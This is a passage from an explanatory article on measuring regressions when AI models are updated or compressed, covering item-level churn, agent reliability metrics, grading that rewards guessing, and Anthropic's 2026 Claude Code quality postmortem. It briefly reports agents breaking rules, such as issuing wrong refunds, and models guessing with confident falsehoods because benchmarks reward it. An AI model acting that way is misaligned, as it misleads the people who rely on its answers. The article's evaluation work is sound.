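Suppose both versions pass an item 70% of the time. With one run each, the item has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of looking like a loss when nothing has changed. Real losses are also easy to miss. An item whose pass rate falls from 80% to 40% will look like a loss 48% of the time, unchanged 44% of the time and like a gain 8% of the time.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), which Xu and Wu cite, found that single runs missed 42% of the items on which results had reliably changed in one model update. Cacioli studied two updates, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3. All four are small open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters. Each model answered 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, ten times. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared these results with a single greedy run, in which the model always picks the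 most probable next token. The greedy runs showed no change on 179 of the 425 items with reliable changes.

Single runs in Cacioli's study flagged 329 items, and 83 of those flags (25%) were false. Cacioli reports this as 25% of unchanged items, and Xu and Wu repeat this, but the false flags cover only about 5% of unchanged items.

The 42% is a rough figure because the test for a reliable change was lenient. For the Llama pair, the stated cut-off was a shift of 0.167 in the pass rate, so an item that went from five correct answers in ten to seven counted. If an item's true pass rate is 50% in both versions, chance produces a gap of two or more correct answers about half the time. The paper also gives two different totals for the reliably changed Llama items, 426 and 591. For the Qwen pair, 254 items got worse, which was within the range Cacioli got by permuting the version labels.

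Xu and Wu's own data are stronger evidence against relying on single runs. For each item and model, they drew one of the 50 runs at random and compared the result with the classification based on all 50. The full data contained 202 reliable regressions across all the benchmarks and model pairs. The single runs showed a loss in 87 of these, no change in 105 and a gain in 10. They also showed losses on 88 other items, of which 54 were inconclusive on the full data, 26 were practically equivalent and 8 were reliable improvements. A team investigating every apparent loss would therefore have found that about half were on items with no established regression.

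Sometimes noise explains all the churn in which questions a model answers correctly. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models to judge which questions they can answer, then checking whether the training had changed which ones they could. It compared five attempts per question before training with five after. On average, the two sets disagreed 0.9 percentage points less than expected for two sets of five attempts both made before training.

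Cacioli suggests running each item three times, which gives a reliability coefficient of 0.90 across the benchmark, but three runs are too few to establish that any particular item has changed. Even if an item goes from passing all three runs to failing all three, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10.

### How far the shares generalise

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to improve. They screened 11 candidates by running 30 items from each, ten times per model, and counted the items that at least one model passed between 10% and 90% of the time. A benchmark qualified if at least 35% of its sampled items met this criterion. Omni-MATH hard had 70%, IFBench 57% and SuperGPQA 43%. Some better-known benchmarks did not qualify, including GPQA Diamond with 27% and MMLU-Pro with 7%.

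This is a sensible way to study change, since items that every model always passes show no change. But it probably makes regressions look more common than they are elsewhere. If all the SuperGPQA regressions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were among items with headroom, about 12% of those items regressed. The same rate on MMLU-Pro would affect less than 1% of all items. This estimate is crude because each headroom figure is based on 30 items. Still, a company whose tasks are easy for both versions should expect far fewer regressions than the table shows.

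The screening didn't favour losses over gains, so it doesn't explain why every benchmark showed both. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) found the same mixture outside OpenAI's models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, they had models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but misgraded 5.7% of the passages that the older version had graded correctly.

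The effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under one grading prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Teams that use a language model as a grader should therefore keep the grader fixed when comparing a candidate with a baseline.

### Negative flips

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues call an image a negative flip if the old image classifier labels it correctly and the new one doesn't. They compared two networks that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If gains and losses were equal, switching from one network to the other would introduce errors on about one image in 20 without changing the average accuracy.

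*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports negative flips across a standard set of language tasks. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a negative flip rate of at least 1.55% when only the random seed used in training changed. Some losses may come with any retraining, so finding them doesn't mean the developer made a particular mistake.

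Published negative flip rates are not always comparable. Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the total number of items, but Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the number of items the old model got right. If the old model in the opening example got 600 of the 1,000 items right, the 80 losses are 8% by the first definition and 13.3% by the second.

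Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues cut the negative flip rate of a retrained classifier from 6.44% to 2.35% this way, while its error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. For language models, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, trained a small add-on called a compatibility adapter, which removed up to 40% of negative flips.

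Customers who use a model through an API can't retrain it this way, and they can't easily predict which items will break. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs on open-weight models, including low confidence and large shifts in the model's output probabilities. No single sign worked best across all tasks and updates, and the losses were not limited to the items that were hardest for the old model.

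### When losses under a net gain matter

If every failure is equally harmful, the net score is all a user needs. A company that labels a million product photos once has little reason to care that the new model gets different photos wrong. But if a new failure does more harm than a fix does good, a model with a higher score can be worse overall. For example, a model that gains 100 items and loses 80 is worse overall if each loss does more than 1.25 times as much harm as each gain does good.

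New failures are likely to do more harm when people have learned to work around the old ones. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, with paid online workers who used an AI's advice to spot defective objects. Workers earned four cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they declined it, so they could earn more by learning which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better than they would have without the update if the new version made no new errors, but worse if it made errors on objects the old version had handled correctly, even though its advice was more accurate overall.

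Losses also matter more when they fall on one kind of task. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, used five GPT-3.5 models to detect toxic comments and found that 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong across updates. In a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of these losses were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of related items, which they call slices, because single predictions change too often to be useful tests. For a moderation tool, toxic discussions would be an obvious slice.

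In a system with several parts, many losses in one part never reach the user. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines upgrades to the search component of a system that finds passages and then answers a question from them. On one benchmark, when an upgrade lost relevant passages that the old search had found, the final answer went from right to wrong in 15% to 21% of cases. In most of the other cases, the answer was already wrong before the upgrade. A team that counted only search failures would have greatly overestimated the harm to users.

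Customers of a commercial API may not be able to keep the old version. As *When the Model Retires* (2026) notes, every request to a retired model fails from the shutdown date, and Anthropic retired all its Claude 3.x models between October 2025 and April 2026. Before such a shutdown, an item-level comparison is mainly useful for finding which prompts to rewrite and which tasks to move to another model.

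## Pass rates and reliability

Two systems can have the same pass rate and still behave very differently when someone runs them again. Suppose agent A always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves every task with probability 0.7. Five runs of each task separate them:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 70% | 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% |
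| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 70% | 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8% |

These agents are the two extremes. If runs are independent, any agent with a 70% pass rate will on average solve between 17% and 70% of tasks in all five runs, and the pass rate alone can't narrow that range. The hypothetical coding agent became more like B when its benchmark score rose six points but the number of tasks it solved in all five runs fell.

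Which agent is better depends on what happens after a failure. If a program can check whether a result is correct, it can rerun agent B until one attempt succeeds, which makes B almost perfect. But if an airline let an agent settle each refund request once, with nobody checking, B would fail at random, and two customers with the same claim could get different answers. With agent A, staff could learn which requests fail and handle those themselves. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting success in all of k runs, because average accuracy measures capability and doesn't show whether a system will perform correctly on repeated demands.

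### Twelve metrics

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one aspect of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) identified four recurring concerns in how industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time, and robustness is whether it withstands changes in its conditions. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how much harm its failures cause. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

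| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average divergence between the action frequencies of two runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between the action sequences of two runs |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−V), where V is the average variation in cost, time and so on, relative to the mean |
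| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
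| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity, counting only tasks in which it broke a rule |

Agent A has an outcome consistency of 1, because p is 1 or 0 on every task and both values give (2p − 1)² = 1. Agent B's is (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so high consistency is good only when the pass rate is also high.

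Measured outcome consistency also depends on the number of runs. The 0.16 assumes that p is known exactly. Agent B would score 0.33 on average with five runs per task and 0.44 with three, because a few lucky or unlucky results make a task look more consistent than it is. Outcome consistency is therefore not comparable between studies that used different numbers of runs.

The two agents can also differ on the predictability metrics. Agent A could earn a perfect Brier score by reporting full confidence on the tasks it solves and none on the others. If agent B can't tell its successes from its failures, the best it can do is report 70% every time, for a score of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. It would then be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a reviewer choose which results to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, and a value of 0.5 is no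 better than chance.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, with equal weights. The Brier score alone stands for predictability, since it reflects both calibration and discrimination. They report safety separately, as

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm)

which is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity.

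### Results for 15 models

The study tests 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks in which a general assistant must find an answer by browsing the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates customer service. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, and excluded the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them.

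Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. In further runs they reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

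Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Reliability therefore improved but lagged behind accuracy, and its component dimensions changed at different rates.

Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most models handled faults and format changes so well that these tests barely distinguished them, but rewording the instructions still caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

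The clearest sign of a regression is in predictability. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they judged more accurately how often they succeed. But their discrimination, the ability to tell which of their answers were wrong, did not improve on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse. An upgrade that improves both accuracy and calibration could therefore make stated confidence a less reliable way for a team to choose which cases to send to a reviewer.

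### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose software ran the tests, publishes the scores behind these trends. Readers can compare two OpenAI models released about four months apart using HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
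| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Mix of actions | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Order of actions | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Resources | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| Faults | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Environment | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Prompts | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| Safety | 0.968 | 0.962 |

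Ten of the twelve metrics rose, one was already at its maximum, and the other, compliance, fell and lowered the safety score. The published figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 78 runs, rather than the five per task that Rabanser and colleagues describe. If there were 78 runs, GPT-5.2 broke a rule in four of them and GPT-5.5 in five. A difference of one run in 78 is far too small to establish a regression.

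With three runs per task, GPT-5.2's outcome consistency score of 0.795 means that it had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 means that it had mixed results on five. But much of GPT-5.2's consistency came from seven or eight tasks that it failed every time, whereas GPT-5.5 failed only two or three every time. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 46–50% to 69–73%, a gain at least as large as the 19-point rise in accuracy. So a customer who needs the agent to succeed every time got the full benefit of the upgrade, even though outcome consistency rose by only 0.034.

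The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA; models are usually overconfident. The study doesn't cover later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show whether the lag persists.

### Objections to the index

Current agents with the same pass rate can differ in reliability, as A and B do, because they are well short of solving every task. Rabanser and colleagues give this answer to the objection that reliability improves along with a model's other good qualities. They accept that a model that solved every task would be perfectly consistent, and that it could be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence.

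The claim that the metrics are independent of accuracy is harder to defend, because the Brier score depends on it. An agent that always states its average success rate gives no information about individual tasks, yet it scores 1 − a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. This baseline is 0.761 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.837 at GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2's actual score of 0.695 was worse than its baseline, and GPT-5.5's 0.844 was only slightly better. Higher accuracy alone would have produced about half of the 0.149 improvement. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from capability is one of several and may not suit every setting.

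The size of the lag also depends on how we measure gains. GPT-5.2 already scored 0.92 for robustness on τ-bench, so that score could rise by at most 0.08, while accuracy could rise by 40 points. If we measure each gain as a share of the remaining shortfall, GPT-5.5 removed 48% of the shortfall in accuracy and about 40% in reliability. By that measure, reliability lagged accuracy only slightly between these two models. The stronger evidence for a lag comes from GAIA, where reliability barely moved across two years of releases.

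Weighting the measures equally is also a choice. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives scores on what must be GAIA of 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, which average 0.79. A team that gave consistency half the weight and split the rest equally would get 0.74. Some teams might want to give consistency less than a third, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would not be much use. Rabanser and colleagues expect users to reweight or drop metrics, and they single out consistency of actions as important for auditing but possibly undesirable in creative work.

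The choice of tasks makes a similar difference, since GPT-5.5 scores 0.89 on τ-bench. The researchers used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and 26 tasks is a small sample. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the setting that maximises accuracy. Faulty tasks can also make an agent look overconfident, because it may solve a task confidently and be marked wrong when the official answer is the mistake. Calibration improved markedly when the researchers dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks.

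An engineer would object that none of this is reliability in the usual sense, which is the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents don't yet have an agreed definition of failure or a fixed range of conditions, so they offer measurements to use in the meantime. Pan and colleagues would have teams define both for each system now. They add that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold when the prompt, model or tools change, in which case a team would have to retest the affected parts for every candidate.

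### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall score leaves out safety because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. Consider an agent that behaves safely in 99% of tasks and does the worst possible harm in the other 1%. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were a fourth dimension with equal weight, the agent's overall score would be only 0.0025 lower than with a perfect safety record, and a trivial improvement in calibration would make up the difference. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, which gains elsewhere can't offset.

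But their safety score has some of the same weakness, because it multiplies frequency by severity. A severe violation has a weight of 1 and a minor one a weight of 0.25, so an agent that deletes one database in 100 tasks gets the same 0.99 as an agent with four minor violations. A team worried about deleted databases should count severe violations separately.

Taken literally, the constraint would also have blocked the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 because of a single run. More runs would help separate a real deterioration from bad luck, but measuring rare events takes a great many runs. Even if an agent broke no rules in 78 independent runs, its true violation rate could be nearly 4% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). GPT-4o also adds errors of its own, since it judges both whether the agent broke a rule and how serious the breach was.

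### Grading that rewards guessing

An agent that recognises it will probably fail can decline the task or ask for help, but a pass rate gives it no credit for doing so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps to explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is about 1 in 365.

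"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", among them Omni-MATH, IFEval and SWE-bench. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" might score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

This makes it easy for a benchmark gain to hide a regression. Suppose the baseline answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The candidate answers the same 60 correctly but guesses at the other 40, with a 15% chance of being right on each.

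| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong | 0 | 34 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong score | 60 | 66 |
| Score with one point off per wrong answer | 60 | 32 |

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold t. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score for answering is then

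p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of one point, 0.75 gives three (the paper prints two, which doesn't match its formula), and 0.9 gives nine. The question itself would state the threshold. A model could then do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence was high enough. If the threshold is hidden, a bold model wins under mild penalties and a cautious one under severe penalties, and the ranking depends on a number that the developers had to guess.

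The argument shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how many of the falsehoods we see result from this. The same paper attributes a large share of errors to pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text. But training experiments suggest that models respond to this incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" on mathematics problems. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

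*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, after training with a rule that gave full marks both for a correct answer and for an explicit admission of uncertainty. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that it answered about 27% of all the questions wrongly, whereas the original model, which rarely abstained, got most of them wrong. But accuracy across all questions fell slightly, so a gate that checked only that measure would have rejected the trained model.

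A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on τ-bench were no more accurate on the tasks where they stated the highest confidence than on tasks chosen at random. If such a model answered only above a confidence threshold, it would withhold good answers along with bad ones. Kalai and colleagues also concede that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining is crude. Some wrong answers are worse than others, and a model can also express doubt by hedging or asking a question.

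They want existing benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence beside many prominent benchmarks that reward guessing. This is a fair point about public leaderboards, but it applies less to a company with its own gate, which can count wrong answers separately and block a release based on that count. The company would also have to track how many questions the model attempts, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have earned full marks under the rule used to train Qwen3-8B.

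## Speed and cost savings that reduce quality

Many changes to an AI system aim to make it faster or cheaper. Speed or cost is then the target metric, and quality is a guardrail metric, which the change must not worsen by more than a stated margin. The team has to show that nothing important got worse, which is often harder than showing a gain.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers can save time and money by having the model handle fewer tokens or by making each one faster or cheaper to process.

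| Method | Saving | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning per answer | The model writes fewer tokens before it answers | More mistakes on problems that take several steps |
| Discarded context | The model processes less of the earlier conversation | It loses facts, or its reasons for earlier choices |
| Shorter output | The model writes fewer tokens to the user and between actions | Missing detail, and less written working to build on |
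| Compressed weights | Each token needs less memory and computation | Small errors in every calculation, which can tip close decisions |

Anthropic used the first three on Claude Code within seven weeks in 2026, and each made the product worse for a different reason.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April 2026, users' complaints had three separate causes, none of which affected customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

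| Change | In effect | Models | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly lower intelligence, much less delay |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Bug not found |
| Word limits added to the instructions | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No regressions |

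Anthropic knew that the first change would reduce quality somewhat. When it released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high, and some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the interface seemed to freeze. Medium effort avoided the longest waits and made users' usage limits last longer, so Anthropic made it the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the higher default.

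The tests had detected the loss, so more tests of the same kind would probably not have changed the decision. Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind. The loss was slight on average but may have been larger on hard tasks, where extra reasoning should help most. The number of people who kept the medium setting was also a poor guide to what they wanted, since people often leave defaults alone.

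The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, with every request. Prompt caching stores the processed text to make the next request cheaper, but the cache drops it after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team on an extreme case, in which a user returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and the next message takes up a significant share of their usage limit.

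To reduce that cost, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. The model kept only its latest block of reasoning and went on editing code without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also made the cached text useless, so a change meant to save tokens may have used more of them. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their limits sooner than expected.

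The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

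Anthropic later ran its code review tool on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the engineers already knew which pull requests to check.

For the third change, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. Several weeks of testing found no regressions. During the later investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the instructions one at a time, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the limits.

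In a large set of evaluations, at least one will usually show a drop by chance, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be due to chance. Anthropic does not name the evaluation or give its size, and a small test can easily miss a loss of this kind. If 12% of 200 tasks change outcome between two versions, the difference in pass rate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so noise could hide a three-point drop. Rerunning a test for several weeks can reduce noise, but it won't reveal the loss if the tasks never require the kind of writing that the limits suppress.

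### Why the causes were hard to separate

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort and the caching bug were both in effect, but only people who resumed idle sessions encountered the bug. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was in effect. Anthropic began investigating in early March, when the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

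InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but it is consistent with the symptoms she found. A team could track a similar measure, such as how many files an agent reads before its first edit, without writing new test tasks.

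Anthropic said it made the first two changes to reduce latency, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that it mainly wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions. The Decoder linked such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power, and reported that the hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, had risen 48%. A company short of computing power has a reason to accept quality losses that its users wouldn't, though the measured loss is the same whatever the motive.

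Anthropic's remedies address the second and third failures most directly. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and will use ablations to find the effect of each line. Changes intended for one model will apply only to that model, and the code review tool will have access to more repositories. Anthropic also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that could trade intelligence for something else.

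The first failure is harder to prevent this way. Better tests can show Anthropic more precisely how much a faster setting reduces quality, but someone still has to decide how much quality to give up for a shorter wait. The postmortem announces higher defaults but gives no general rule for making that choice. Before testing, a team could write down the largest drop it would accept from a faster default, such as one point on hard coding tasks, and ask users whether they would accept that tradeoff.

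### Compressed models that keep their scores

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Quantization stores them less precisely, for example with four bits each instead of 16, which cuts their memory use to roughly a quarter. Other methods remove weights or whole layers. Developers usually justify these savings by showing that the compressed model scores almost as well as the original.

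Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested whether a similar score means similar behaviour. They compared six quantization schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven tasks. Accuracy differed by no more than 2%, but with five of the schemes many answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. These flips, as they call them, affected up to 13.6% of answers. The sixth scheme, which kept the weights at eight bits and the rest of the calculation at 16, caused very few flips.

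Compression can turn nearly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a multiple-choice question has only one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Rounding the weights changes every probability slightly, which mostly changes the answer when the gap is small, and gaps tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

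Suppose the original model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. At those rates, the compressed model would get 3.0 of those 60 wrong and change its answers to 5.3 of the other 40. If 40% of those changes were to the correct option (a little above the one-in-three rate of chance), it would gain 2.1 correct answers. Accuracy would fall by 0.9 points, while 5.1% of the answers would switch between correct and incorrect.

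A regression on individual items can matter even when gains elsewhere offset it. Developers have a further reason to count flips after compression, because the compressed model is supposed to stand in for the original. Dutta and colleagues therefore argue that developers should measure how much the model's behaviour has changed as well as how capable it is. They also acknowledge that flips are only a warning. Accuracy may be enough if the product's task closely resembles the benchmark.

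The researchers found signs of an actual loss of quality in longer answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, GPT-4 gave the original Llama-2-70B an average of 7.43 out of 10 and the compressed versions between 6.80 and 7.23. The researchers also read some answers themselves, a check they call subjective, and found that the 4-bit model more often ignored instructions and made mistakes. When told to start every sentence with the letter A, it capitalised the second word of each sentence. Results for the smaller models were mixed, with some compressed versions scoring higher than the originals.

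Those models are now several generations old, and compression has improved. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Churn, here as a share of all items, had these medians:

| | Median churn | Median change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' compressions of 2023-era models | 13.7% | 2.6 points |
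| One company's compressions of Llama 3.1 | 4.8% | 0.9 points |

The newer models change about a third as many answers as the older ones. But the change in accuracy has shrunk by the same factor, so churn is still about five times as large as the change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The sample covers only results that people chose to publish, so these figures may not be typical of compression in general.

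An unchanged model can also give different answers when rerun, because details such as how the software groups requests affect the arithmetic. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) therefore reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders, and compares the resulting flips with those after compression. This control is worth copying because a team might otherwise blame compression for ordinary noise.

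Changed answers aren't necessarily worse. A common alternative to counting flips is KL divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities differ from another's. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that KL divergence tracks how much two models disagree, but not whether the changes are better or worse, so a team also needs to measure accuracy or some other aspect of quality.

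### Showing that nothing got worse

Developers often call a compressed model "near-lossless" because a test found no significant difference from the original. A test with too few items will rarely find a significant difference, even if one exists. Singh examined 16 claims of this kind in research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents. None stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Ten gave no number at all, and the other six quoted a result obtained afterwards.

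A proper claim of equivalence sets a margin m first, then tests whether the data rule out a loss larger than m and a gain larger than m. Singh estimates the number of items required as

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m]²

where d is the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong. The number 1.645 sets a 5% limit on wrongly passing each test, and 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of success when the models are truly equal. Across all the comparisons the median d was 12%, so a margin of two points requires 1,855 items and a margin of one point requires 7,420.

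These numbers are too low for the purpose Singh gives. Each of the two tests fails 20% of the time, so the models pass both only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the first figure from 1,855 to about 2,570. A gate that only has to rule out a loss needs just one test, so 1,855 is correct in that case.

Singh's own experiment used fewer items. It tested two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with the methods GPTQ and AWQ, on the same 1,000 GSM8K word problems. The GPTQ version scored 74.3% and the AWQ version scored 73.7%, but they often succeeded on different problems. Only the GPTQ version solved 9.1% of the 1,000, and only the AWQ version solved another 8.5%. Both methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In five of eight such comparisons, drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher, so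 a team choosing between them on a gap this small would mostly be choosing by luck.

### Fast code that skipped the work

Developers can also speed up a system by rewriting its kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. The new kernels should produce the same output as the old ones, so it should be simple to check them by running both versions on the same input and comparing the results.

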